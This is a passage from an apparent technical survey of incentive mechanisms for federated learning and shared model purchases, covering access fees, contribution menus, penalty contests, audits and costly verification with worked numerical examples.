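If outside money is available, the coordinator can reimburse each member for exactly what its work costs, so members have no reason to avoid work and care only about whether the model is good enough. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* shows that they will then truthfully report what kind of data they have. But the coordinator must already know the unit costs, since reimbursing reported costs would reward members for overstating them.

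Alkarmi and colleagues use payments between members that add up to zero. Each member proposes how much everyone should contribute and a price for each member's data. The payments then reimburse members for their work and charge them according to how much they benefit from an additional example. In equilibrium, the group does the efficient amount of work. The three members would process 256 examples and bear about 40, 33 and 26 per cent of the cost. The members never report their valuations or costs, but the result depends on their proposals reaching an equilibrium. The method also requires at least three members to benefit from each member's data, so it doesn't cover a pair of firms.

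Four years after Huang and colleagues' paper, some new designs still don't account for private information. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that the coordinator knows or can estimate the value and cost of each possible group. It explicitly leaves for future work the problem of getting members to reveal their types.

### Promised work and finished work

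A truthful rule doesn't ensure that members do the work they promise, and shirking can be hard to spot. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) describes three ways a member that has done no work can fake an update. The member can return the model it just received, return that model with a little noise added, or calculate an update from the difference between the last two models.

Huang and colleagues suggest testing each member's update on a separate validation dataset, mainly to defend against sabotage. But according to *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, free-riders can manipulate their updates in ways that such a test has difficulty detecting. For example, a free-rider can submit a copy of the current model, which performs just as well as the original. To enforce a minimum, the server needs evidence that the member did the work, such as a cryptographic proof or a record that others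 can audit.

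## How should the threshold be set, and what does it waste?

An access threshold that members can't influence gives them no reason to lie, whatever its level, so a coordinator can look for the level that leaves the group best off. A fee that is too low doesn't cover the cost, while one that is too high keeps out members the group could have served at no extra cost.

### One fee for a large group

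Take a large group whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (in thousands of dollars, say), and a model that costs c per member. The coordinator knows this spread but not who has which valuation. At a fee of f, a share 1 − f of the members will pay, so the fee raises f(1 − f) per member. The best fee is the lowest one that covers the cost:

$$f(1-f) = c$$

A share f of the group refuses to pay, and these members value the model at f/2 on average, so the waste is f²/2 per group member.

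| Cost per member | Lowest sufficient fee | Members without access | Gain per member | Possible gain | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.405 | 0.41 | 99% |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 94% |
| 0.21 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.245 | 0.29 | 84% |
| 0.24 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.26 | None | 100% | 0 | 0.24 | 0% |

The average valuation is 0.5, so the group should buy whenever the cost per member is below 0.5. But no fee raises more than 0.25 per member, so if the cost is higher than that, the group can't fund the purchase and loses the whole gain from it.

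Norman (2004), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, showed that the gap between a fixed fee and the best voluntary, self-financing rule shrinks to zero as the group grows, so a cleverer rule would hardly help a large group. The working-paper version, Norman (2002), gives the condition for a yes-or-no purchase. If the fee that raises the most money brings in less per member than the cost per member, the chance of a purchase under any voluntary, self-financing rule falls to zero as the group grows. If it brings in more, the chance under the best rule rises to one.

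The result assumes that valuations are independent and that the cost grows in proportion to the group's size. If the cost stayed the same as more members joined, the fee and the waste would both shrink towards zero.

### Why members with high valuations pay

Samuelson asked why a broadcaster should keep out any family that would enjoy a programme, since an extra viewer costs nothing. Norman quotes the question and answers that exclusion gets the other viewers to pay.

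In a group of 10,000, one member's report has almost no effect on whether the group buys. If the coordinator gave everyone the model, a member who values it at 0.8 could report 0, pay nothing and still get it. With a threshold of 0.2, that member would lose access by reporting 0, so it pays the fee. It won't pay more than 0.2, because a report of 0.2 gets it the same model. Free access for members below the threshold would add only 0.02 of value per member, but everyone else would then claim to be below it too.

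Exclusion is useful only because the group needs both voluntary participation and a balanced budget. If it could force members to pay or had a rich enough sponsor, keeping anyone out would be a waste. Even a small subsidy helps, because it lets the group lower the fee. Lowering the fee from 0.2 to 0.19 loses 0.0061 of revenue per member and adds 0.00195 of value, so each dollar a sponsor gives to replace lost revenue creates about 32 cents of value. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.39 creates almost two dollars of value per dollar of subsidy.

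A developer seeking the highest profit would charge 0.5 whatever the cost. At a cost of 0.16, this reduces the total gain, including the developer's profit, from 94 to 63 per cent of what is possible. Norman finds that in a large group such a developer decides whether to supply the good in nearly the same way as a coordinator who cares about the members, but excludes too many of them. If the developer can also choose the good's quality, it sets it too low.

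Charging recognisable groups different fees can make a purchase possible that a single fee can't finance. Suppose half the members are small firms with valuations between 0 and 1, and half are large firms with valuations between 0 and 2. If the purchase costs 0.36 per member, fees of 0.4 for small firms and 0.8 for large firms exactly cover it, while no single fee raises more than 0.33 per member.

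Bundling can also reduce exclusion. If the group is buying two models that each cost 0.21 per member, and a member's two valuations are independent, separate fees of 0.3 exclude 30 per cent of members from each model. A single fee of 0.47 for both covers the cost while excluding only 11 per cent, and it preserves 94 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 84 per cent under separate fees. Fang and Norman (2008), in *Optimal Provision of Multiple Excludable Public Goods*, study members who each have either a high or a low valuation for every good. They find that bundling can even let a group supply goods it could not finance separately. But with two goods, bundling stops helping if members who want one are too likely to want the other.

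### Small groups and wrong forecasts

A fee that just covers the cost on average will often raise too little. With ten members and a cost of 0.16 each, a fee of 0.2 needs eight payers, and there are enough payers only 68 per cent of the time. The coordinator does better by charging 0.27, which needs six payers and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. This keeps 86 per cent of the possible gain, counting any money left over as a gain to whoever receives it. With 100 members, the best fee is about 0.24 and keeps about 91 per cent.

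The fee also depends on a forecast of valuations, which the coordinator might base on past projects. Suppose the coordinator of a large group expects valuations of up to 1, but they turn out to be spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. A fee of 0.2 then raises only 0.15 per member, so the group doesn't buy. A fee of 0.22 would have been enough and left the group 0.21 per member better off. A fee of 0.25 would have worked in either case, and loses only about 3 per cent of the possible gain if the original forecast is right. So it is usually better to set the fee a little too high than a little too low.

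The equal-share rule needs no forecast. In the large group with a cost of 0.16, the first price is 0.16, which 16 per cent of the members refuse. The price then rises to 0.190, 0.198 and 0.199, and settles at 0.2, the fee a well-informed coordinator would have chosen. If valuations go up to only 0.8, the price settles at 0.22. At a cost of 0.26, the price keeps rising until nobody is left. Norman describes the fixed-fee result as a justification for average cost pricing, which divides the cost equally among the users.

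Forecasts are especially risky when valuations rise and fall together, as when a whole industry is in a slump. A large group doesn't average out such a shock. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) studies this problem for goods that nobody can be kept from using. In a group of more than two, no rule that treats members alike can make the efficient decision, balance the budget exactly and keep members honest for every possible distribution of shocks. But the budget imbalance needed is small in a large group. In the limit, the group can ask members what the good is worth to them, buy it if the average is above the cost per member, and divide the bill equally. No single report affects the outcome, so members lose nothing by being honest. However, participation isn't voluntary, and members who value the good at less than their share are worse off if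 it is bought.

### When the reports set the minimum

A group that trains a model together also has to decide how much training to do, so it can't just divide a fixed bill. In Huang and colleagues' system, the server calculates the best minimum contribution from the members' reports, so members may lie to change it.

Take the three members from the previous section, with valuations of 220, 180 and 144 and unit costs of 1, and add a fourth with a valuation of 20 and the same unit cost. With a common minimum of t, all four do exactly the minimum if t is at least 25. The fourth member takes part as long as

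$$20\,\ln\left(1+\sqrt{4t}\right) \ge t$$

which holds up to about 55.3 examples. The group would like to do more training than that, but would lose the fourth member. The server therefore sets the minimum at 55.3, and the fourth member gains nothing from taking part.

| Fourth member's report | Minimum | Its true gain | Group's true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the truth) | 55.3 | 0 | 1,338 |
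| 15 | 39.0 | 13 | 1,312 |
| 13 | 85.3 | 0 (excluded) | 1,285 |

If the fourth member reports 15, the server infers that this member would leave if it had to process more than 39 examples. If the member reports 13, the server would have to set the minimum at about 33 to keep it in, and does better to train with the other three. The lowest report that keeps the fourth member in is just under 14, which gains that member nearly 16.

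The member that would leave first always has this incentive, because the server raises the minimum until that member's reported gain is zero.

The fourth member can gain even more by understating its data, because Huang and colleagues don't let the minimum exceed the smallest dataset in the group. If it honestly reports a valuation of 20 but claims to have only 30 examples, the minimum falls to 30 and it gains almost 20. The group's total drops to 1,279, slightly less than the other three could achieve without it.

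Without the fourth member, no member is close to leaving, but they disagree about the minimum. The server would choose 85.3, while Member 1 would prefer 104 and Member 3 67. Member 2 would prefer 85, so it has almost no reason to lie. Member 1 can get the minimum it wants by reporting a valuation of 336 instead of 220, and Member 3 can do the same by reporting 32 instead of 144. Each gains only about 2, because small changes in the minimum matter little to a member close to its preferred level. If both lie, the lies almost cancel out and the minimum is 86, but each then has a reason to lie more.

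The three could vote instead. Starting from 34, the coordinator asks whether to raise the minimum by one example and repeats this until a majority refuses, which happens at 85. No member can gain by voting against its own preference. Hellwig mentions the related result that, when each person has one preferred level and likes others less the further they are from it, only combinations of votes between neighbouring levels are safe from manipulation by groups. But the vote doesn't measure how much each member cares. Members may also stop voting truthfully when a higher minimum could drive someone out, because a member might then like both a low minimum with everyone and a high minimum without the weakest member better than a minimum in between.

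### Fixing the minimum in advance

If the coordinator chooses the minimum from past projects, current members can't influence it. An imperfect choice may reduce the total payoff only slightly. At a minimum of 45, all four members take part, the fourth gains 8, and the total payoff is 1,325, only 1 per cent below the best. At 60, the fourth member leaves and the total falls to 1,272. When members contribute work, a minimum that is slightly too low is safer than one that is slightly too high, because nearly all the training still gets done. The opposite is true of the fixed fee, where falling slightly short of the cost loses the whole purchase.

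Past data are less useful if the same firms keep working together. The fourth member would have a reason to understate its valuation this year if its report helped set next year's minimum. The coordinator could use data from other groups, but their members may value the model differently.

### Thresholds from the other members' reports

A coordinator can also use current reports, as long as a member's own report doesn't affect its threshold.

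Suppose a developer has already built the model for the four firms with valuations of 70, 50, 35 and 20. The developer charges each firm the price that would have raised the most from the other three, based on their reports. Firm 1 faces a price of 35. For Firm 2, prices of 35 and 70 would raise the same amount from the others, so the developer charges the lower one. Firms 3 and 4 face prices of 50 and 35, and both refuse. The developer raises 70. A common price of 35 would have raised 105, but the developer could choose it only by using Firm 3's own report. In a large group, leaving out one report would hardly change the price.

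Unlike this method, the equal-share rule guarantees that a group can cover a particular cost. It still sets each firm's threshold from the other firms' reports. If the cost is 100, for example, Firm 4's threshold is 25, because the other three firms would each pay 25 if it joined them.

The method works for money because a member doesn't care what the others pay, as long as the purchase goes ahead. But in joint training, each member benefits from the others' work. Suppose the coordinator of the three-member group sets each member's minimum at the amount that would be best for the other two if they trained as a pair.

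| | Minimum if all are honest | Minimum if Member 1 reports 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Member 2 | 84.5 | 137.7 |
| Member 3 | 93.2 | 146.4 |
| Total | 252.6 | 359.0 |

Honest reports lead to almost exactly the right amount of training. But Member 1 gains 37 by doubling its reported valuation, because the others then do 106 more examples while it does no more itself. Members 2 and 3 have the same incentive. To avoid this, the coordinator must set the minimum without using a report from anyone who will benefit from the work.

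### Learning from a random sample

One way to set the threshold is to pick some members at random, base it on their reports, and leave them out of the project. These members then have no reason to lie, but they also have little reason to answer carefully.

Even one report can be useful to a seller. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a result for a seller that charges a price equal to the valuation of one randomly chosen person. On average, this price raises at least half as much revenue as the best price, as long as the distribution of valuations is *regular*, meaning that a graph of revenue against the share of people who buy never curves upwards.

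The proof is geometric. Because the price comes from a random member, the share of people who buy at that price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average revenue is the area under the graph of revenue against that share. The graph lies on or above a triangle that has the same base and peaks at the best revenue. The triangle's area is half the best revenue, so the average revenue is at least half the best. With valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average revenue is 1/6, which is two thirds of the best possible 1/4.

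A group with a bill to pay can't rely on an average. At a cost of 0.16 per member, a price taken from a single report covers the cost only if it is between 0.2 and 0.8, which happens 60 per cent of the time. Some of the prices that cover it are also much too high, so on average the group keeps only 35 per cent of the possible gain. At a cost of 0.21, the chance of covering it falls to 40 per cent.

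Larger samples do much better. A coordinator could ask 100 of 10,000 members and add a safety margin for sampling error. It would typically choose a fee of about 0.24 and keep a little over 90 per cent of the possible gain. In a group of 200, the same sample would leave half the members out, and a group of four is too small to sample at all.

A developer can avoid setting anyone aside by offering the model only to the half of the group with the highest reports and charging each of them the highest report from the other half. Hartline describes a rule of this kind that also guarantees, on average, half of the best revenue for regular distributions. In the four-firm example, the developer would serve Firms 1 and 2 and charge them 35 each. The developer needs no forecast, but it turns away half the group even when it would earn more by serving nearly everyone.

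### Choosing for the worst case

A coordinator with no past data and too few members to sample can look for a rule that works tolerably well whatever the valuations are. Which rule to choose depends on how "tolerably well" is defined. Hartline compares three standards for a seller with one customer, and the table applies them to a customer whose valuation is between 10 and 100.

| Standard | Price | Lowest average revenue | Lowest share of best revenue | Largest shortfall |
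|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guaranteed revenue | Always 10 | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| Highest guaranteed share of the best revenue | Random, from 10 to 100 | 3 | 30% | 70 |
| Smallest shortfall from the best revenue | Random, from 37 to 100 | 0 | 0% | 37 |

Hartline prefers the second standard for rules that must work at any scale, because it treats small and large sales alike. But a group that gets nothing unless it covers its bill has more reason to care about guaranteed revenue.

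Even the average valuation can be useful. *Robust Private Supply of a Public Good* (Zhang, 2021) considers a seller who knows each member's average valuation and the range of possible valuations, and who wants the highest guaranteed revenue. If the seller can exclude people, the best rule bases each member's access only on that member's own report, because in the worst case the other reports reveal nothing about that member.

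The guarantee is much lower than what a better-informed seller could raise. If valuations lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, the highest guarantee from a fixed fee is 0.086 per member, at a fee of 0.29. In the worst case, many members value the good at just under the fee. Setting each member's fee at random raises the guarantee to about 0.19, but a seller that knows the valuations are spread evenly could raise 0.25. Members may also object to random fees that charge one firm more than an identical competitor.

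If nobody can be excluded, the coordinator has to set a provision threshold instead. Yang and Yang find the best rule for a public project when members' information is correlated and honest reporting must remain each member's best choice once the reports are known. The designer combines the reports into a score and compares it with two thresholds. The project goes ahead if the score is above the higher threshold, doesn't if it is below the lower one, and goes ahead with a fixed probability if it is in between. The best rule always has this form, but the designer must know how the members' information is correlated to calculate the score and the thresholds.

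A group that insists on an exactly balanced budget has even less choice. In *Optimal Robust Divisible Mechanisms for Public Goods*, Andreyanov, Copic and Jeong study rules that keep reports truthful whatever the members believe, for a good that can be provided in any amount. Under a mild technical condition, such rules are equivalent to lotteries over posted prices. Whatever the designer believes about the members, some simple posted price does at least as well as any lottery.

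Brooks and Du (2023), in *Robust Mechanisms for the Financing of Public Goods*, give up truthful reports to get a stronger guarantee. Each member chooses a number and pays a share of the bill proportional to it. Total spending rises with the sum of the numbers, but more and more slowly. Suppose the first 40 units fund half the training and the next 60 fund the rest. If one firm chooses 30 and another 40, they fund three quarters of the training and split the bill 3 to 4. A firm that chooses a lower number pays less but also gets less training. The loss of training is largest when the total is low, which discourages members from lowering their numbers until no training is funded.

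The rule guarantees some gain whatever the members know or believe, and the guaranteed gain approaches the full possible gain as the good becomes more valuable. The rule also works well if the designer slightly misjudges the good's value. A later paper, *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Brooks and Du, 2025), argues that rules designed for difficult cases tend to work well in other cases too.

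However, the guarantee holds only if each dollar spent is worth at least a dollar to the average member. If it is worth less, Brooks and Du show that for some patterns of private information no voluntary, self-financing rule can achieve more than a negligible gain, even if everyone knows that the good is worth buying. The four firms are far from meeting this condition. The model costs 120, so each dollar spent on it is worth only 36 cents to the average firm. Their average valuation would have to rise from 44 to 120, at which point the average firm could justify buying the model alone.

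## What do graded rewards, penalties and audits add?

A single minimum requires the same contribution from every member, however much their costs differ. If it is low enough for a member with old computers to accept, a member with cheap computing power contributes far less than it would be willing to. A coordinator can instead offer several levels of contribution, charge penalties, or check what members report.

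### A menu of contributions

Suppose a fully trained model is worth 100 to every member, however many examples the group processes. Processing a thousand examples costs a low-cost member 1 and a high-cost member 2. A low-cost member could gain 20 by training a smaller model alone, while a high-cost member would gain nothing that way. The coordinator wants the group to process as many examples as possible.

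If the coordinator knew everyone's costs, it could ask low-cost members for 80 thousand examples and high-cost members for 50 thousand. But if costs are private, low-cost members will claim to have high costs and do only 50 thousand. The coordinator can prevent this with a menu of two options:

| | 20 thousand examples for a model worth 40 | 80 thousand examples for the full model |
|---|---|---|
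| Low-cost member's gain | 20 | 20 |
| High-cost member's gain | 0 | −60 |

Low-cost members are only just willing to take the larger option, and high-cost members prefer the smaller one, so each member's choice reveals its cost. Economists call this *screening*.

The next table shows how many thousand examples two different groups would process.

| Rule | Eight low-cost members, two high-cost | Three low-cost members, seven high-cost |
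|---|---|---|
| Costs known | 740 | 590 |
| Single minimum of 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Single minimum of 80 | 640 | 240 |
| Menu | 680 | 380 |

The menu beats both minimums in the first group. Low-cost members must gain at least 20 with or without the menu, because otherwise they would train alone. The coordinator therefore gives up nothing by adding the small option, which attracts extra work from high-cost members. In the second group, the single minimum of 50 is better. The menu is also wasteful, because high-cost members get a model worth 40 when a copy of the full one would cost nothing. But if the coordinator offered them the full model for 20 thousand examples, low-cost members would take that option too.

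Wang and colleagues solve the general problem for any number of possible costs. Number the types from the highest unit cost, c₁, to the lowest. The option for type i requires mᵢ units of data and earns a model with an expected value of tᵢ. No type may prefer another type's option:

$$t_i - c_i m_i \ge t_j - c_i m_j$$

Each type must also gain at least fᵢ, which is what it could gain by training alone. With five types, the first condition requires 20 comparisons. But in the best menu, each type is exactly indifferent between its own option and that of the next costlier type, so the coordinator needs only four of them, as long as cheaper types never do less work. The value of each model is then

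$$t_i = f_1 + c_1 m_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{i} c_k\,(m_k-m_{k-1})$$

For each additional unit of data, a contributor receives just enough extra model quality to cover the cost of that unit to the type that is meant to stop there. This follows the same logic as paying a separate critical value for each batch of work, with model quality in place of money. The lowest-cost type always gets the best model, and the highest-cost type is no better off than if it had trained alone.

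The coordinator also has to promise models before it knows how good they will be. It knows how many members there are but not how many of each type, so it can't predict the total amount of data. Wang and colleagues therefore have the coordinator promise, for each option, a fixed fraction of the full model's eventual value.

In the main numerical example, a perfect model is worth 100, and a unit of data costs a high-cost member 0.02 and a low-cost member 0.01. A high-cost member training alone would use 716 units and get a model worth 69.6, and a low-cost member would use 1,149 units and get one worth 75.6. Under the best contract, both contribute more and get better models than they would alone. If high costs are likely enough, the best contract has a single option. With ten members, that option could require about 1,900 units from each, which would leave a low-cost member about 10 better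 off than training alone. Private information lowers model quality most in small groups where the two types are about equally likely.

Wang and colleagues also simulate a group whose highest unit cost is 500 times its lowest. The type with the highest unit cost, 0.5, contributes 104.3 units and gets a model worth 52.2. Its contribution also costs 52.2, so it only breaks even, although they present this result as evidence that small firms can gain from collaboration. The firm breaks even because the coordinator aims to maximise accuracy, and a coordinator that cared about the members' gains would ask for less.

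The method assumes that everyone values accuracy equally and that the coordinator knows how likely each cost is. The menu leaves low-cost members indifferent between the two options, so if the coordinator misjudges their costs even slightly, they may take the small one.

### Lower accuracy as a threat

If costs are known, the coordinator can threaten members with a worse model without ever having to give them one. In the main design of *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, a member that collects no more examples than it would alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that point, each additional example raises its model's accuracy by slightly more than the example costs, so the member keeps collecting until it gets the full model. Under the paper's simplified formula for accuracy, a member of a very large group collects almost three times as many examples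 as it would alone.

Every participant gets the full model, but none is better off than if they had trained alone, because the extra work uses up the whole gain. The benefit goes to the people who use the model, such as passengers in safer self-driving cars.

The coordinator needs to know a member's cost to decide where the extra reward should start and how fast it should rise. In a very large group, a member that claimed eight times its true cost would get the full model for a quarter of the work under the same formula. An appendix covers the case where each member's cost is private and has two possible values. The solution is again a menu, in which high-cost members get a worse model and low-cost members may keep an information rent.

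### A prize for the middle report

FACT, the rule Bornstein and colleagues propose, combines a penalty for doing too little with a contest for reporting costs truthfully. It requires payments from members.

Suppose six members have unit costs close to 1. A member's total loss is 10,000 divided by the number of examples used for its model, plus the cost of its own work. A member training alone would process 100 examples and have a loss of 200. If all six process 100 examples and share the results, each has a loss of 116.7. But a member that processes nothing while the other five each process 100 has a loss of 20.

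FACT works in four steps:

1. Each member reports its unit cost. The server calculates how many examples a member with that cost would process alone, here 100.
2. The server charges a penalty that rises steeply if the member does less. At one possible setting, the penalty is 41.7 for processing 100 examples and 195.6 for processing none. The total loss is then 158.3 for a member that does its part and 215.6 for a free-rider.
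3. Each member pays a fee equal to its remaining gain over training alone, which is 41.7 for a member that does its part.
4. After training, the server sorts the members into random groups of three. In each group, the member with the middle reported cost wins about three times the average fee, here 104.

The winners end up with a loss of about 96, and the others with 200, the same as if they had trained alone.

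A higher penalty lowers a member's fee by the same amount, because the fee is whatever gain remains after the penalty. Together, the two payments always equal what the other members' data are worth to that member, as the proof in the paper's appendix shows. The member therefore faces the same choice it would face alone and does the same amount of work whatever cost it reported. The reported cost affects only its chance of winning the prize.

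To win, a member needs one rival with a lower report and one with a higher report. If a share F of the other reports are lower than its own, the chance of this is

$$2F(1-F)$$

| Share of other reports that are lower | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 18% |
| 25% or 75% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% |

The best report is therefore the median of the others' reports, whatever the member's own cost is. A member that knows its cost is higher than 90 per cent of the others' has an 18 per cent chance of winning if it reports honestly and a 50 per cent chance if it reports the median. With a prize of 104, lying raises its expected winnings by about 33.

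Bornstein and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each member thinks any other member's cost is equally likely to be above or below its own. They call this "no collusion", but it assumes much more than the absence of collusion. It may be reasonable for a member that knows nothing about the others. But a firm that rents its chips can compare its bill with published prices, and a small hospital probably knows that it pays more per scan than a large one.

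They also call truthful reporting each member's dominant strategy, but the best report depends on what the others report. If all the other members claimed a cost of 10, an honest member with a cost of 1 would never be in the middle. It would do better to claim 10 as well and have a chance in a three-way tie. It is therefore an equilibrium for all members to report the same number, whatever it is, and the reports would then give the server no information about their true costs.

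The experiments don't test the assumption about beliefs. In the main ones, 16 members trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and members did best when they reported their true cost. But the simulation drew rival costs from a bell curve centred on each member's own true cost, with a standard deviation of a tenth of that cost. This makes every member the median by construction. Overstating the cost by 10 per cent lowers the chance of winning from 50 to 27 per cent. If the curve were centred 10 per cent below the member's true cost, an honest report would win 27 per cent of the time and understating the cost by 10 per cent would win half the time.

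The experiments are better evidence that members benefit from joint training. Compared with training alone, FACT reduced the average loss by a factor of up to three on CIFAR-10 and four on MNIST. In a skin-cancer test, ten simulated hospitals trained a model to classify images of skin lesions, and their loss was 66 per cent lower than if each had trained alone.

A server could get these benefits without asking members for their costs. It could charge each member what the others' data are worth to that member, then return the money through an ordinary lottery. Members would do the same work as under FACT and would have nothing to misreport.

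A fairer experiment would change one member's report while keeping the others' costs fixed. Zhang and colleagues did this in a simulated market where members buy and sell trained models. An honest member gained 617, while one that reported at least twice its true cost gained nothing. But they didn't test smaller overstatements, which are less likely to price a member out of the market.

### Paying exactly what the work costs

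Members may also want to misrepresent what kind of data they have. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* reports an experiment in which a model worked better for a member when more of a fixed-size training set came from that member's own data. In the paper's setting, each member needs a model accurate enough for their own cases. Members' unit costs are known, but only they know how common each kind of case is in their data. A planner uses their reports to decide how many examples each should contribute.

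The planner pays each member its known unit cost times its assigned work, plus a constant:

$$p_i = c_i m_i + C_i$$

Suppose an accurate model is worth 100 to each of two hospitals, and each example costs them 1. The planner assigns 60 examples to one and 40 to the other, and pays them 60 and 40. The payments cover their costs, so each hospital gains the model's full value of 100. If the first hospital misreported its cases to cut its share to 20 examples, its payment would also fall to 20. It would save nothing and might get a model that fails on its own patients. This is true whatever the other hospital reports, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

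The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule would also make members honest, but it requires the cheapest division of work, which the paper proves is NP-hard to find. The paper uses a faster, approximate method instead. For two members, it also shows that reimbursement is essentially the only truthful option if the planner uses a suitable approximation and each member's report affects its payment only through the assigned work.

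Somebody has to provide the 100 that the hospitals receive. The planner can recover some of it by making the constants negative, which amounts to charging a joining fee. If it can withhold the model and knows that neither hospital could train an adequate one alone for less than 50, it can charge each 50 and break even. But the cost of training alone depends on data that only the hospitals know. If the planner sets the fee too high, a hospital will leave, as with any other access threshold.

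The planner must already know the unit costs, because members would overstate them if asked. According to the paper, these costs are often public, for example when a platform sets a price per label or meters computing time.

### How large a fine, and how many checks?

If costs aren't public, a coordinator may still be able to audit them. Suppose a sponsor reimburses Firm 1 for processing 100,000 examples. The work costs the firm 8 (in thousands of dollars), but it claims 13. Write G for the gain from the lie, q for the chance of a check, and L for everything the firm loses if caught, including the repayment. Honesty is best if

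$$L \ge \frac{G}{q}$$

| Chance of a check | Loss needed to deter a lie worth 5 | Loss needed to deter a lie worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 15 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 |
| 20% | 25 | 75 |
| 10% | 50 | 150 |

A sponsor could save on audits by checking few claims and imposing huge fines. But a small firm can't pay 150, and a contract may limit the penalty. If the most a firm can lose is 30, the sponsor must check at least one claim in six to deter the lie worth 5, and at least half of all claims to deter the lie worth 15.

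The sponsor doesn't know how much a firm is gaining by overstating its cost, so it has to set the audit rate for the lowest-cost firm that might have made the claim. If the work could cost as little as 6, a firm claiming 13 might be gaining 7, and the sponsor should audit 23 per cent of such claims. It would need to audit half of the claims of 21. Honest firms with high costs therefore face the most audits.

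Audits also make mistakes. Suppose an audit catches 80 per cent of liars but wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest firms. Only the difference between these rates, 75 percentage points, deters lying. If firms are audited 20 per cent of the time, deterring a lie worth 5 requires a loss of 33.3, instead of the 25 that would be enough if audits made no mistakes. An honest firm would then lose 0.33 on average.

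Auditing helps by reducing the information rent. In an earlier example, a coordinator paid 18 for work that cost 10, because it had to pay members the critical value. With enough checks and large enough fines, it could reimburse true costs instead and save up to 8, minus the cost of the audits.

A group that doesn't use money can punish a liar by withholding the model, but this may not hurt much. In the three-member training group, Member 1 could gain 79 by passing its work to Member 2. If the coordinator caught it and withheld the model, Member 1 could train alone and end up no worse off than if it had been honest, so only certain detection would deter it. A minimum contribution, fixed in advance, makes the threat stronger:

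| Minimum | Gain from lying | Loss if caught | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 79.1 | 100% |
| 10 | 49.1 | 69.1 | 71% |
| 20 | 19.1 | 59.1 | 32% |
| 27 | None | Not applicable | None |

A threshold can therefore replace some of the audits, which is useful because Member 1 can tell the same lie by overstating its cost or understating its valuation. An auditor could examine Member 1's electricity bills, but would find it much harder to check how much Member 1 wants the model.

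### Checking only the claims that matter

A coordinator can save more by choosing carefully which claims to check. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study an organisation with a single item to give away, such as a grant, that every candidate wants. Each candidate knows privately how much the organisation would benefit from choosing them. The organisation can't use payments, but it can pay to check a claim. The usual revelation principle doesn't cover such checks, so Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman extend it to include them.

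The best rule has a favoured candidate and a threshold. The favoured candidate wins without a check unless someone else's claim, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold. In that case, the organisation checks whichever candidate has the highest claim minus checking cost, and that candidate wins if the claim is true.

For example, suppose two firms want a free month on a computing cluster. The benefit of choosing either is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and a check costs 8. With F(x) as the chance that a firm's benefit is below x, the critical claim t* satisfies

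$$\int_0^{t^*} F(x)\,dx = 8$$

This gives t* = 40. If the other firm claims less than 40, the favoured firm gets the cluster without a check, for an average benefit of 50. If the other firm claims exactly 40, choosing the better firm would raise the average benefit to 58, but the check would cancel the gain of 8. Checks are therefore worthwhile only for claims above 40.

| Rule | Average benefit after checking costs |
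|---|---|
| Choose at random | 50 |
| Always check the higher claim | 58.7 |
| Favoured firm, threshold claim of 40 | 60.8 |
| Benefits known | 66.7 |

Neither firm can gain by lying. If the firm that isn't favoured exaggerates to get above 40, it wins only if it passes a check. The favoured firm's report makes no difference when the other firm reports below 40. When the other firm reports above 40, the favoured firm is also checked if it makes the highest claim. Losing the prize is penalty enough, so the organisation doesn't need fines. Honesty remains best even for a firm that knows the other's report. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, show that the organisation would gain nothing by requiring only Bayesian truthfulness.

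*Costly verification in collective decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) extends the approach to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to provide a public good. Members can either vote or make a specific claim about what the good is worth to them. The coordinator deducts the cost of a check from each specific claim, and checks a claim only if the decision would have been different without it.

Suppose a grant would pay the 120 for the four firms' model, a check costs 4, and the coordinator counts a vote without a claim as a valuation of 25. With valuations of 70, 50, 35 and 20, the first three firms make claims, which count as 66, 46 and 31 after subtracting the cost of a check. The fourth firm's vote counts as 25, which brings the total to 168. No single claim is decisive, so the coordinator buys the model without checking anything.

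If the valuations are 35, 35, 35 and 5, the total is too low and the coordinator doesn't buy. Under the rule without checks, Firm 1 could force the purchase by claiming 45. With checks, this claim would still raise the total enough, but because it would be decisive, the coordinator would check it, discover the lie and refuse to buy.

The rule is vulnerable to two firms lying together. If Firms 1 and 2 both claimed 60, the total would be 168. Neither claim would be decisive, because the other would be enough to trigger the purchase. So the coordinator would check nothing and spend 120 on a model worth 110.

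Erlanson and Kleiner assume that the coordinator can impose the harshest available penalty, which does no harm if nobody lies. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) consider a prize whose winner can lose only part of the prize's value for a false claim. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. If the penalty could take away only 60 per cent of the prize's value, a candidate below the threshold who lied to get onto the shortlist and won would still keep 40 per cent. To remove the incentive to lie, the rule has to shortlist at least 40 per cent of the candidates who honestly report being below the threshold.

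### Testing the data

An honest cost report is worth little if the member then fakes the work. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, reward members for data that help a model predict a hidden test set. If D is the submitted data and T the test set, the score is

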